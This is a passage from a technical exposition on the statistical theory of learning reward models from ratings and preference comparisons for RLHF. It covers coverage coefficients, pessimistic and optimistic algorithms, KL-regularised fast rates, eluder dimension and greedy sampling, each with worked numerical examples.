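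This works for ratings because a network with $W$ nonzero weights has an estimation error of about $W/n$, up to logarithms, and a squared approximation error of about $W^{-2/p}$. Choosing $W=n^{p/(2+p)}$ makes both about $n^{-2/(2+p)}$, the critical-radius rate. The proof can cover the network class at a single radius of $1/n$ because, for a fixed number of weights, using such a small radius adds only a logarithmic factor to the estimation error. Comparisons need an additional condition because choice probabilities close to zero are hard to estimate. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* assumes that the data seldom pair responses with very different rewards.

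## How does reward error turn into a guarantee about the trained policy?

The bounds so far limit the average error of a fitted reward on responses from the policy that collected the data. Training then moves the model towards responses with high fitted rewards, which may be rare in the data. A guarantee about the trained policy therefore has to combine the reward error with a coverage coefficient. KL regularisation makes the suboptimality gap depend on the square of the reward error, so the number of samples needed for a gap of $\epsilon$ grows like $1/\epsilon$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$.

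In the earlier example where the reference policy gives the second of two responses one time in a thousand, suppose the true rewards are (0.5, 0) and the fitted rewards are (0.5, 1). On data from the reference policy, the mean squared error is only 0.001. But at $\eta=10$ the trained policy gives the second response 13% of the time, so the mean squared error on its own responses is 0.13. Training has made the policy worse, raising its suboptimality gap from the reference policy's 0.0004 to 0.115.

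### Coverage coefficients

The coefficient $D^2$, which Zhao and colleagues used earlier to choose the cover radius, compares reward errors on a single response with those on the data:

$$D^2(x,a)=\sup_{r,r'\in R}\frac{\big(r(x,a)-r'(x,a)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[(r-r')^2\big]},\qquad D^2=\sup_{x,a}D^2(x,a).$$

If the mean squared error under the reference policy is $E$, the squared error on any single response is at most $D^2E$.

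The other coefficient compares probabilities and ignores the reward class. For a set of policies $\Pi$,

$$C=\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\,\sup_{x,a}\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_0(a|x)}.$$

The mean squared error under any policy in $\Pi$ is then at most $CE$. If $\Pi$ contains every policy, $C$ is one over the probability of the reference policy's least likely response. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, makes $C$ larger than $10^{30}$. Policies of the form $\pi_0e^{\eta r}/Z$, with rewards between 0 and $B$, raise a response's probability by a factor of at most $e^{\eta B}$, or about 22,000 at $\eta=10$ and $B=1$.

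Many proofs need the data to cover only the best policy. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, define the corresponding coefficients as

$$C_*=\sup_{x,a}\frac{\pi^*(a|x)}{\pi_0(a|x)},\qquad D_*^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[D^2(x,a)\big].$$

For linear rewards, $D^2(x,a)$ has an explicit formula. Let $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\varphi\varphi^\top]$ be the matrix of average products of features under the reference policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

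$$D^2(x,a)\le\varphi(x,a)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\varphi(x,a),$$

with equality if the class contains differences in every direction. The average of the right-hand side under $\pi_0$ is the trace of $\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma$, which is the number of features $d$. So $D^2$ is at least $d$ for such a class, whatever policy collects the data. A carefully chosen policy can bring it down to order $d$ through G-optimal design, a method for spreading samples across the directions of the feature space. A language model's own responses carry no such guarantee.

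If each response in the two-response example has its own feature, $\Sigma$ has diagonal entries 0.999 and 0.001, and $D^2(x,a)$ is about 1 for the common response and 1,000 for the rare one. Their average under the reference policy is 2, the number of features. With true rewards of (0.5, 0) and $\eta=10$, the best policy gives the rare response about seven times in a million, so $D_*^2$ is about 1.01. If the true rewards were (0.5, 1), the best policy would give it 13% of the time and $D_*^2$ would be about 130.

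For a table of rewards, $D^2(x,a)$ is one over the probability that a sample contains prompt $x$ and response $a$. Summing over the table gives $D_*^2\le SA\,C_*$.

For comparisons, Zhao and colleagues subtract a prompt-dependent shift from the numerator and put the variance within each prompt in the denominator. In the linear case, this replaces each feature vector with its difference from the prompt's average.

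### When the two coefficients disagree

Neither coefficient bounds the other up to a constant, as Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) show with two linear examples in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*. Their objective uses the forward KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, which penalises a policy for assigning low probability to responses that the reference policy gives.

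In the first example, $D_*^2$ exceeds $C_*$ by a factor on the order of the dimension. There are $d=2A+1$ responses, each with its own feature. The reference policy gives $2A$ of them probability $1/(2Ak)$ each, for some $k>1$, and gives the last one the rest. $A$ of these rare responses are good, with reward 1, and all other responses have reward 0. At $\eta\ge2$, the best policy puts at least half its probability on the good responses. It spreads that probability evenly, so it raises each good response's probability by a factor of at most $2k$. But $D^2(x,a)=2Ak$ for each good response, so $D_*^2$ is at least $Ak$. With 101 features, $k=10$ and $\eta=2$, $C_*$ is about 11 and $D_*^2$ is about 570.

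In the other example, $C_*$ is larger than $D_*^2$, for a reason unrelated to dimension. Three responses have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the third response's reward is the sum of the other two. If the reference policy gives the third response with probability 1/1000 and $\eta=2$, the best policy gives it with probability 1/2. $C_*$ is then about 501, and it grows without limit as the third response becomes rarer under the reference policy. $D_*^2$ stays near 3, because ratings of the first two responses determine the reward of the third.

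### Overestimation and pessimism

Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy for the fitted reward $\hat r$. Since $\hat\pi$ scores at least as high as $\pi^*$ under $\hat r$,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*-\hat r]+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r-r^*].$$

This holds with or without a KL penalty. The last term is the main difficulty, because $\hat\pi$ tends to choose responses whose reward $\hat r$ overestimates. If the data cover every policy, each expectation is at most $\sqrt{CE}$. With $E$ of order $\log N/n$, on the order of $C\log N/\epsilon^2$ samples are enough.

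Zhu, Jiao and Jordan (2023) showed that, for linear rewards without such broad coverage, a policy trained on the plain maximum-likelihood reward can fail even when the data cover a good policy. For example, suppose three responses have true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and there is no KL penalty. The dataset compares the first response with the second thousands of times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third response has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood makes its reward as high as the class allows, and the trained policy always gives this worst response. The expected gap from the best response is therefore at least 0.27, however many times the dataset compares the first two.

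A pessimistic learner avoids this problem by keeping every reward function that fits the data reasonably well and judging each policy by the lowest value that any of these functions assigns to it. A single comparison leaves the third response's reward almost unknown, so its lowest plausible reward is low and the learner chooses the first response. For linear rewards, Zhu, Jiao and Jordan keep the weight vectors inside an ellipsoid around the maximum-likelihood estimate. The ellipsoid is narrow in feature directions that the data cover well and wide in the others.

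Zhan and colleagues extended pessimism to general reward classes. Their algorithm keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a fixed slack of the maximum, where the slack is of order $\log(N_{[\,]}(1/n)/\delta)$. With high probability this set contains $r^*$. Write $V_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_\mu[r]$ for a policy's average reward relative to a reference distribution $\mu$. The learner picks the $\hat\pi$ that maximises the smallest $V_r(\pi)$ in the set. Then

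$$V_{r^*}(\pi^*)-V_{r^*}(\hat\pi)\le V_{r^*}(\pi^*)-\min_rV_r(\hat\pi)\le V_{r^*}(\pi^*)-\min_rV_r(\pi^*).$$

The first step holds because $r^*$ is in the set, and the second because $\hat\pi$ has the highest worst-case value. The bound no longer involves the trained policy, only errors in the value of the best policy.

Their coverage coefficient, written $D_\mu$, is the largest possible ratio of such an error to the root-mean-square error in reward differences over the dataset. The error bound for comparisons limits the latter, so the gap is at most

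$$D_\mu\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c\log(N_{[\,]}(1/n)/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa$ is the factor for converting choice probabilities to rewards and $c$ is a constant. Setting this equal to $\epsilon$ gives a sample size of order $D_\mu^2\kappa^2\log N_{[\,]}/\epsilon^2$. Coverage multiplies the log bracketing number. The same bound holds with any other well-covered policy in place of $\pi^*$, and for linear rewards it recovers the guarantee of Zhu, Jiao and Jordan.

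Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that finding the policy with the best worst case is computationally hard in general. For practical use, they suggest penalizing reward functions that fit the data poorly instead of excluding them.

### Why KL regularisation gives a faster rate

Early analyses of the KL-regularised objective kept the $1/\epsilon^2$ rate because they used the same kind of argument. Zhao, Ji and colleagues identify this argument in work by Xiong and colleagues, where the two policies' KL terms cancel in the proof, leaving only an average reward error. The bound then falls as $1/\sqrt n$.

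Keeping the KL terms gives a better result. Let $\Delta=\hat r-r^*$, and let $\pi_\gamma$ be the best policy for the reward $r^*+\gamma\Delta$, so that $\pi_0^{\ast}=\pi^*$ at $\gamma=0$ and $\hat\pi$ is the policy at $\gamma=1$. For each prompt, the normalising constant $Z_\gamma$ of this policy satisfies

$$\frac{d}{d\gamma}\log Z_\gamma=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}[\Delta],\qquad\frac{d^2}{d\gamma^2}\log Z_\gamma=\eta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\gamma}(\Delta).$$

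Substituting the closed forms of the two policies into the earlier KL formula for the suboptimality gap, and integrating by parts, gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\int_0^1\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\gamma}(\Delta)\,d\gamma\le\frac\eta2\max_{0\le\gamma\le1}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}[\Delta^2].$$

Zhao and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to prove the same inequality with $\eta$ in place of $\eta/2$. Their bound on the gap is $\eta$ times the expected squared reward error under some policy between the best one and the trained one.

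The square appears because the regularised objective is flat at its maximum, so a slightly wrong policy loses very little. For example, if two responses have true rewards 0.50 and 0.59 and the learner overrates the first by 0.10, then without a KL penalty it always gives the first response and loses 0.09. With $\eta=1$ and a reference policy that gives the responses equal probability, the gap in the regularised objective is only about 0.00125. If the true difference and the error both shrink by a factor of ten, the unregularised loss falls by a factor of ten, to 0.009, but the regularised gap falls by a factor of a hundred.

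With a squared error of order $\log N/n$, the number of samples needed is of order $\eta\log N/\epsilon$ times a coverage factor. At $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\eta=1$, the slow rate gives $1/\epsilon^2=10{,}000$ and the fast rate gives $\eta/\epsilon=100$. Both must be multiplied by $\log N$ and the factors the rates omit.

Those omitted factors differ between theorems, so the actual saving may not be a hundredfold. A small gap is also easier to achieve when the penalty is strong. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, their variance is at most 1/4, and the identity above limits the gap of the untrained reference policy to $\eta/8$. At $\eta=1$, that policy is already within 0.125 of the best regularised score.

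### Two-stage sampling

The fast bound contains the squared error under $\pi_\gamma$, which is neither the policy that collected the data nor one that the learner can sample from. Zhao and colleagues handle this with the two-batch algorithm from earlier, which takes $m$ ratings from $\pi_0$ and $n$ from the intermediate policy $\pi_1$. The sample sizes are

$$m=\Theta\!\left(\eta^2D^2B^2\log\frac{N(\varepsilon_c)}\delta\right),\qquad n=\Theta\!\left(\frac\eta\epsilon B^2\log\frac{N(\varepsilon_c)}\delta\right),$$

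where $\Theta$ leaves out constants. For comparisons, $e^B$ replaces $B^2$.

The first batch is large enough to bring both the intermediate and the final fitted rewards within $1/\eta$ of the truth on every response that $\pi_0$ can give. The rewards behind $\pi_\gamma$ and $\pi_1$ are therefore within $2/\eta$ of each other, and the two policies' probabilities for any response differ by a factor of at most $e^4$, or about 55. An average under $\pi_\gamma$ is then at most $e^4$ times the same average under $\pi_1$, which the second batch bounds directly.

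The coverage coefficient affects only the first batch, whose size depends on the target $\epsilon$ only through the cover radius. In the total of $\eta^2D^2+\eta/\epsilon$, coverage adds to the $1/\epsilon$ term rather than multiplying it. The first batch can still be much larger than the second. At $\eta=10$, $D^2=1000$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the two terms are 100,000 and 1,000. The $1/\epsilon$ term is larger only when $\epsilon$ is below $1/(\eta D^2)$, which is 0.0001 here.

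Zhao and colleagues get a weaker result when they use probability ratios in place of $D^2$. They use a local version of $C$ that considers only policies within a KL divergence of $2\eta B$ from the reference policy. Their bound is then of order $(C\eta/\epsilon)\log N$, so coverage multiplies the fast rate. They leave open whether a bound in which coverage is additive is possible.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the algorithm on synthetic data with five actions. Each context was a random unit vector in 10 dimensions, and the reward of an action was the inner product of the context with a hidden vector of length 5. The reference policy chose actions uniformly, and they repeated each trial 10 times. With comparison feedback, splitting the data equally between the two stages gave a much smaller suboptimality gap than taking the same number of samples from the reference policy alone. The strength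 of the KL penalty also strongly affected how much data the learner needed.

Coverage in this experiment is about as good as it can be. The reward has 50 free parameters, and the formula for linear rewards gives $D^2=50$ for ratings and 40 for comparisons. The benefit of the second stage therefore comes from spending samples on actions that the trained policy chooses, and we can learn little about rare responses from this experiment. It also uses a single reward class, so it does not test whether the amount of data required grows with $\log N$.

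### Pessimism with a KL penalty

Often a developer has only a fixed dataset from the reference policy and cannot collect a second batch. Zhao, Ji and colleagues obtain the fast rate in this setting with an algorithm called KL-PCB, for rewards between 0 and 1. It fits $\bar r$ by least squares and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

$$\hat r(x,a)=\bar r(x,a)-\beta\,D(x,a),\qquad\beta^2=\frac{128}{3n}\log\frac{2N(\varepsilon_c)}\delta+18\,\varepsilon_c.$$

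The output is the usual closed-form policy for $\hat r$. The quantity $\beta^2$ bounds the mean squared error of $\bar r$ under the reference policy, by the same covering argument as before. The product $\beta^2 D^2(x,a)$ bounds the squared error on each response, so with high probability $\hat r$ never exceeds $r^*$. In the two-response example, the penalty is about 32 times larger for the rare response than for the common one.

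Because $\hat r$ is never too high, the proof can replace the awkward policy $\pi_\gamma$ with $\pi^*$. The derivative of the squared error along the path from $\pi^*$ to $\hat\pi$ is

$$\frac{d}{d\gamma}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}[\Delta^2]=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\gamma}(\Delta^2,\Delta)\big].$$

When $\Delta$ is never positive, $\Delta^2$ falls as $\Delta$ rises, so the covariance cannot be positive. The squared error is therefore largest at $\gamma=0$, under the best policy. Intuitively, moving towards $\hat\pi$ takes probability away from the responses that $\hat r$ underrates most.

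The error in $\hat r$ is at most $2\beta D(x,a)$, which gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Delta^2]\le4\eta\beta^2D_*^2.$$

On the order of $\eta D_*^2\log N/\epsilon$ samples are enough. The data only need to cover the best policy well, but the coverage term $D_*^2$ is multiplied by $\log N/\epsilon$. For linear rewards, both $D_*^2$ and $\log N$ can grow with the number of features, so the bound can grow with the square of that number.

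Whether KL-PCB or two-stage sampling has the smaller bound depends on the target. The table uses $\eta=10$, $D^2=1000$ and $D_*^2=50$, and leaves out constants and $\log N$.

| Target gap | Two-stage sampling, $\eta^2D^2+\eta/\epsilon$ | KL-PCB, $\eta D_*^2/\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 101,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.001 | 110,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.0001 | 200,000 | 5,000,000 |

Zhao, Ji and colleagues tested the dependence on coverage in simulations with 100 actions and 20 features. They compared a uniform reference policy with policies that chose mostly among the worst 4 or the worst 20 actions. Under KL regularisation, the suboptimality gaps differed consistently between the reference policies. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a similar difference appeared at small sample sizes and shrank as the data grew.

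The difference nearly disappeared in the simulations when they replaced the KL penalty with one based on the $\chi^2$ divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily. Their theory predicts this because, for such penalties, the gap is at most a multiple of $\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\Delta^2]$, the error that the data control directly. The sample-size guarantee therefore needs neither a coverage coefficient nor pessimism. However, the stronger penalty keeps the best policy closer to the reference policy, so a small gap guarantees only that the trained policy is near-optimal for a more conservative objective.

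For the forward KL penalty, the covariance argument fails because the derivative can have either sign. The forward-KL paper uses pessimism in a different way and proves a bound of order $\eta C_*D_*^2\log N/\epsilon$, which depends on both coverage coefficients. It is not known whether both are necessary.

### When the penalty is too weak

The fast rate is proportional to $\eta$, so it loses its advantage as the penalty weakens. Pessimism also gives a bound that does not involve $\eta$. Since $\hat r$ never exceeds $r^*$, the term for overrated responses in the earlier inequality cannot be positive, and

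$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*-\hat r]\le2\beta D_*.$$

The same algorithm therefore satisfies both bounds, and needs a number of samples of order

$$\min\left\{\frac\eta\epsilon,\frac1{\epsilon^2}\right\}D_*^2\log N.$$

The two expressions in the braces are equal at $\eta=1/\epsilon$. For a target of $\epsilon=0.01$, the fast rate stops helping at $\eta=100$. Lower bounds also switch from $\eta/\epsilon$ to $1/\epsilon^2$ at this point. Two-stage sampling reaches the slow rate there too, because its first batch, of order $\eta^2D^2$, is then of order $D^2/\epsilon^2$. At $\eta=100$, a reward advantage of 0.05 multiplies the odds of a response by about 148, so the regularised policy behaves almost like one that always picks the highest reward.

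## Why do guarantees for online data collection often need a second measure?

A covering number measures how many reward functions a learner has to tell apart, but not how much each query helps to do so, which matters when the learner chooses its own queries. Regret bounds for online learning therefore often multiply the metric entropy, the logarithm of the covering number, by the eluder dimension, which measures how often a new query can reveal something that earlier queries did not. A recent analysis of learning with a KL penalty avoids the eluder dimension, but its bound grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

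### One good response among many

Suppose a prompt has $K$ possible responses. One has a reward of 1, the rest have a reward of 0, and the learner does not know which one has the reward of 1. The reward class contains $K$ functions, one for each response that could have it. Any two of these functions differ by 1 on some response, so the covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ is $K$ at every radius $\varepsilon$ below one half. With 1,000 responses, the metric entropy $\log N(\varepsilon)$ is only $\log 1000\approx6.9$.

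To find the good response, the learner has to try responses one at a time. Even if ratings have no noise, each failure rules out only one function. If each response is equally likely to be the good one, the search takes about $K/2$ queries on average, or 500 here, and no strategy is faster.

If the learner could ask whether the good response is in a given half of the list, it would need only a logarithmic number of queries, or about ten for 1,000 responses. But a query about a single response almost always gets the answer "no". The first such query provides about 0.011 bits of information on average, and the learner needs about ten bits. Comparisons test two responses at once, but under the Bradley–Terry model the good response beats a bad one only 73% of the time, so the learner has to repeat them.

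Predicting rewards is easy in the same example. Always guessing 0 requires no data and has a mean squared error of $1/K$ on responses drawn uniformly at random. Russo and Van Roy use a version of this example in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration* (2013) to argue that complexity measures from supervised learning are not enough for problems where the learner has to find a good action.

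### The definition

Russo and Van Roy named their measure after a politician who has to keep telling reporters something new without letting them work out her true position. A response $a$ is $\varepsilon$-independent of earlier responses $a_1,\dots,a_m$ if some pair of functions $r,r'$ in $R$ satisfies

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^m\big(r(a_i)-r'(a_i)\big)^2}\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad r(a)-r'(a)>\varepsilon.$$

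In other words, two candidates can nearly agree on all the earlier queries and still differ on the new one. The eluder dimension $d_E(\varepsilon)$ is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some $\varepsilon'\ge\varepsilon$, every response is $\varepsilon'$-independent of those before it. With several prompts, the sequence consists of prompt–response pairs.

In the example with one good response, take any $\varepsilon$ below 1 and query the responses in order. As long as at least one other response remains untried, the function that makes the next response good and the function that makes the other one good agree on everything so far. They differ by 1 on the next response, so it is independent of the earlier ones. The last response is not, because $K-1$ failures already identify it. The eluder dimension is therefore $K-1$, or 999 for 1,000 responses. (Russo and Van Roy give it as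 $K$.)

For linear rewards with $d$ features, the eluder dimension and the metric entropy are both of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Once the queries cover every direction of the feature space, they determine the rewards of all other responses.

A small change to a linear class can make its eluder dimension much larger than its metric entropy. Let each response be a unit vector $a$ in $d$ dimensions, and let the reward be $\max(0,\,2\theta\cdot a-1)$ for an unknown unit vector $\theta$. This is a single ReLU neuron, and it gives positive reward only to responses within 60 degrees of $\theta$. A volume argument shows that there are at least $2(2/\sqrt3)^{d-1}$ unit vectors that are all at least 60 degrees apart. If $\theta$ is one of these vectors, the reward is 1 for the response equal to $\theta$ and 0 for the others, as in the example with one good response. For $d=100$, the eluder dimension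 is therefore more than 3 million, while the metric entropy at radius 0.1 is at most $100\log 41\approx371$.

### Adding up the uncertainty

Russo and Van Roy's proof uses both measures. They analyse upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms, which pick the response whose highest plausible reward, given the data, is largest. In round $t$, the learner fits a reward function by least squares and keeps a confidence set $R_t$ of all functions whose summed squared difference from the fit, over the past queries, is at most $\beta$. For the set to contain the true reward with high probability, $\beta$ must be of order $\log(N(1/T^2)/\delta)$, by the same kind of covering argument as for a fixed dataset.

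Let $w_t$ be the largest difference between the rewards that two functions in $R_t$ assign to the response the learner picks. The highest plausible reward of this response is at least the true reward of the best response, since otherwise the learner would have picked the best one. The true reward of the picked response is at most $w_t$ below its highest plausible reward, so the regret in round $t$ is at most $w_t$.

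The eluder dimension limits how often $w_t$ can be large. Suppose $w_t>\varepsilon$, so that two functions in the set differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on the new query. Each is close to the least-squares fit on the past queries, so their summed squared difference there is at most $4\beta$. Now take separate groups of past queries such that the new query is not $\varepsilon$-independent of any group. The two functions must have a summed squared difference of more than $\varepsilon^2$ on every group, so there are fewer than $4\beta/\varepsilon^2$ groups. But if $n$ rounds have a width above $\varepsilon$, the definition of the eluder dimension ensures that one of these rounds has at least $n/d_E-1$ such groups before it. It follows that

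$$\#\{t\le T:\ w_t>\varepsilon\}\le\Big(\frac{4\beta}{\varepsilon^2}+1\Big)d_E(\varepsilon).$$

Adding up the widths for rewards between 0 and $B$ gives

$$\text{regret}\le\frac1T+B\,d_E+4\sqrt{d_E\,\beta\,T},$$

which is of order $\sqrt{d_E\,T\log N}$ for large $T$. For linear rewards, this becomes $d\sqrt T$ up to logarithms. In the example with one good response, the middle term is 999, about twice the average length of the search.

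The same bound holds for Thompson sampling, where the learner draws a reward function from its current posterior distribution and picks the best response according to that function. This avoids a difficult search over the confidence set, but the guarantee is for regret averaged over the prior. Wu and Sun analyse Thompson sampling for preference feedback, and their bound contains log bracketing numbers where Russo and Van Roy's contains the metric entropy.

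When a linear reward is passed through a curved function, Russo and Van Roy's bound on the eluder dimension grows with the square of the ratio between the function's largest and smallest slopes. In the Bradley–Terry model that ratio is $\kappa/4$, or about 38 when rewards range from 0 to 5. This makes the regret bound about 38 times larger, because the bound contains the square root of the eluder dimension and the metric entropy barely changes.

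### From ratings to preferences

Chen and colleagues combined the same two measures for comparisons in 2022. In their setting, people compare sequences of $H$ steps, and the learner also has to find out how its actions change what happens next. Apart from a similar term for learning the environment, their regret bound over $T$ rounds is of order

$$\sqrt{d_E\,T\,\log\big(N(1/T)/\delta\big)},$$

where both measures describe the class of preference functions. This is a bound on preference regret, not reward regret.

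The learner keeps every policy that no other policy clearly beats, and runs the two whose comparison is most uncertain. It cannot pick the policy with the highest plausible value because comparisons do not give absolute values. For linear preferences, the bound is of order $d\sqrt T$, and Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on $d$ and $T$ except by logarithmic factors. If people compare $n$ sequences in each round, the preference term falls by a factor of $\sqrt n$ for the same total number of sequences. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is computationally inefficient.

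Wang, Liu and Jin, in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), instead turn comparisons into ratings so that an existing reinforcement learning algorithm can use them. Whenever the algorithm requests a reward, the learner checks whether all functions in its confidence set give nearly the same value. If they do, it returns that value without asking anyone. Otherwise, people compare the new response with one fixed response many times. The learner then converts the share of wins into a reward difference and shrinks the confidence set.

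The number of interactions with the environment is the same as for learning from ratings. If the existing algorithm tolerates reward errors of up to $g$, the number of comparisons is of order

$$\frac{\kappa^2d_E^2}{g^2},$$

up to logarithms. One factor of $d_E$ limits how many responses require comparisons at all. The other is there because the errors of all these rewards add up, so each one has to be more accurate. The number of comparisons does not depend on a covering number, because the learner estimates each reward separately instead of fitting the whole class to all the comparisons at once.

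The squared dimension can make the number of comparisons very large. For a one-step problem with a table of 1,000 rewards between 0 and 1 and a target gap of 0.1, the formulas give about 100,000 interactions but 2.6 billion comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, the number of comparisons does not grow with the number of interactions, which helps most when the environment is much harder to learn than the reward.

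### Optimism with a KL penalty

None of these bounds use the KL penalty. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an optimistic algorithm called KL-UCB that does, for ratings and rewards between 0 and 1. In each round, the learner fits $\hat r$ by least squares, adds a bonus $b$ for uncertainty, and samples a response from the policy $\pi_t\propto\pi_0e^{\eta(\hat r+b)}$. The bonus is

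$$b(x,a)=\min\{1,\ \beta\,U_t(x,a)\},\qquad U_t^2(x,a)=\sup_{r,r'\in R}\frac{\big(r(x,a)-r'(x,a)\big)^2}{\lambda+\sum_{i<t}\big(r(x_i,a_i)-r'(x_i,a_i)\big)^2},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant and $\beta^2$ is of order $\log(NT/\delta)$. (The theorem prints this as the value of $\beta$, but the regret bound requires it for $\beta^2$.) $U_t^2$ has the same form as the coverage coefficient $D^2(x,a)$, with the learner's actual queries in place of an average over the reference policy.

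The proof of the regret bound mirrors the one for pessimism. With high probability, $\Delta=\hat r+b-r^*$ is never negative, so the mean squared error along the path of policies from $\pi^*$ to $\pi_t$ is largest at $\pi_t$ instead of $\pi^*$. The learner samples from $\pi_t$, so the bound does not need a coverage coefficient, and

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\le\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\Delta^2]\le4\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[b^2].$$

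What remains is a sum of squared uncertainties. Zhao and colleagues define the eluder dimension as the largest value that this sum can take,

$$d_E=\sup_{x_1,a_1,\dots,x_T,a_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^T\min\{1,\ U_t^2(x_t,a_t)\},$$

so it measures the size of the surprises as well as their number. The regret is then of order $\eta\,d_E\log(NT/\delta)$, which the paper summarises as $\eta\,d_E\log N\log T$. Without the KL terms, the proof would add up $b$ instead of $b^2$ and give a regret of order $\sqrt T$.

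For linear rewards, a determinant keeps track of the sum. Let $\Sigma_t=\lambda_0I+\sum_{i\le t}\varphi_i\varphi_i^\top$, where $\varphi_i$ is the feature vector of the $i$-th query and $\lambda_0$ is proportional to $\lambda$. Then $U_t^2\le\varphi_t^\top\Sigma_{t-1}^{-1}\varphi_t$, and each query multiplies the determinant of $\Sigma$ by one plus the right-hand side. If the features have length at most 1, the determinant cannot exceed $(\lambda_0+T/d)^d$. Since $\min\{1,u\}\le2\log(1+u)$,

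$$d_E\le2d\log\Big(1+\frac{T}{d\lambda_0}\Big).$$

A cover of radius $1/T$ has a metric entropy of order $d\log T$, so the regret for linear rewards is of order $\eta d^2\log^2T$.

The KL-UCB bound, averaged over rounds, implies that about $\eta\,d_E\log N/\epsilon$ samples are enough to reach a gap of $\epsilon$. Unlike two-stage sampling, KL-UCB needs no coverage assumption, but the eluder dimension $d_E$ multiplies the $1/\epsilon$ term.

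The paper also extends the result to tasks with $H$ steps, where the regret bound gains a factor of $H^2$. The cover must then include the possible bonus functions as well as the value functions, because the bonus at one step affects what the learner tries to predict at the previous step.

### Why a Gibbs policy explores by itself

Calculating the bonus is hard for a general reward class because the learner has to search over pairs of functions for every response it considers. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* drops the bonus and samples from the closed-form Gibbs policy $\pi_r\propto\pi_0e^{\eta r}$ for the current fitted reward. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, this policy raises or lowers a response's probability under the reference policy by a factor of at most $e^{\eta}$. A greedy learner therefore never completely stops trying a response that the reference policy gives.

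Suppose two responses have true rewards of 0.5 and 1, the current fit estimates them as 0.5 and 0, and the reference policy gives them equal probability. Without a KL penalty, a greedy learner always picks the first response and never corrects its estimate of the second. With the penalty, it picks the second response 38% of the time at $\eta=1$, about once in 150 rounds at $\eta=10$, and about once in $5\times10^{21}$ rounds at $\eta=100$.

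In each round of the online algorithm, the learner draws one response from the greedy policy and one from the reference policy, and a person picks the better one. The regret is logarithmic in $T$, but the bound still contains the eluder dimension, along with an added factor exponential in $\eta$. In linear simulations with six possible responses and $\eta=1$, regret grew at similar rates for greedy sampling and several optimistic algorithms, though greedy sampling ended with slightly more.

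The same property makes pessimism unnecessary with a fixed dataset, provided that the data cover the reference policy's responses. If the dataset compares independent pairs of responses from the reference policy, reaching a gap of $\epsilon$ with a finite class of $N$ functions takes at most $6\eta e^{2\eta+1}\log(N/\delta)/\epsilon$ comparisons. With 1,000 functions, $\eta=1$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 119,000.

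### Removing the eluder dimension

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, prove a regret bound for greedy sampling that does not contain the eluder dimension. They use the fact that the probabilities of any given response under two Gibbs policies differ by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta}$. Every past policy therefore provides useful data about every later one.

In round $t$, the suboptimality gap is at most $\eta S_t$, where $S_t$ is the mean squared error of the fitted reward under some Gibbs policy. That error is at most $e^{2\eta}$ times the error under any earlier policy $\pi_i$, so it is also at most $e^{2\eta}$ times the average over all of them. Least squares bounds the average, with high probability, which gives

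$$S_t\le\frac{e^{2\eta}}{t-1}\sum_{i<t}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\big[(\hat r_t-r^*)^2\big]\le\frac{72\,e^{2\eta}}{t-1}\log\frac{2NT^3}{\delta}.$$

Since $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots$ grows like $\log T$, the total regret is of order

$$\eta\,e^{2\eta}\,\log T\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}.$$

The order is the same for Bradley–Terry comparisons with rewards between 0 and 1. For preferences that do not come from a reward function, the exponential factor is $e^{3\eta}$. The theorems assume finite classes, but Wang and colleagues note that similar arguments extend to infinite classes under suitable conditions on their covering numbers.

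This is consistent with the example with one good response, because a strong KL penalty makes finding that response much less valuable. With 1,000 responses, a uniform reference policy and $\eta=1$, the best policy gives the good response only 0.27% of the time, and staying at the reference policy loses 0.0007 per round. At $\eta=10$, where the penalty is weaker, the best policy gives it 96% of the time, and staying at the reference policy loses 0.31 per round.

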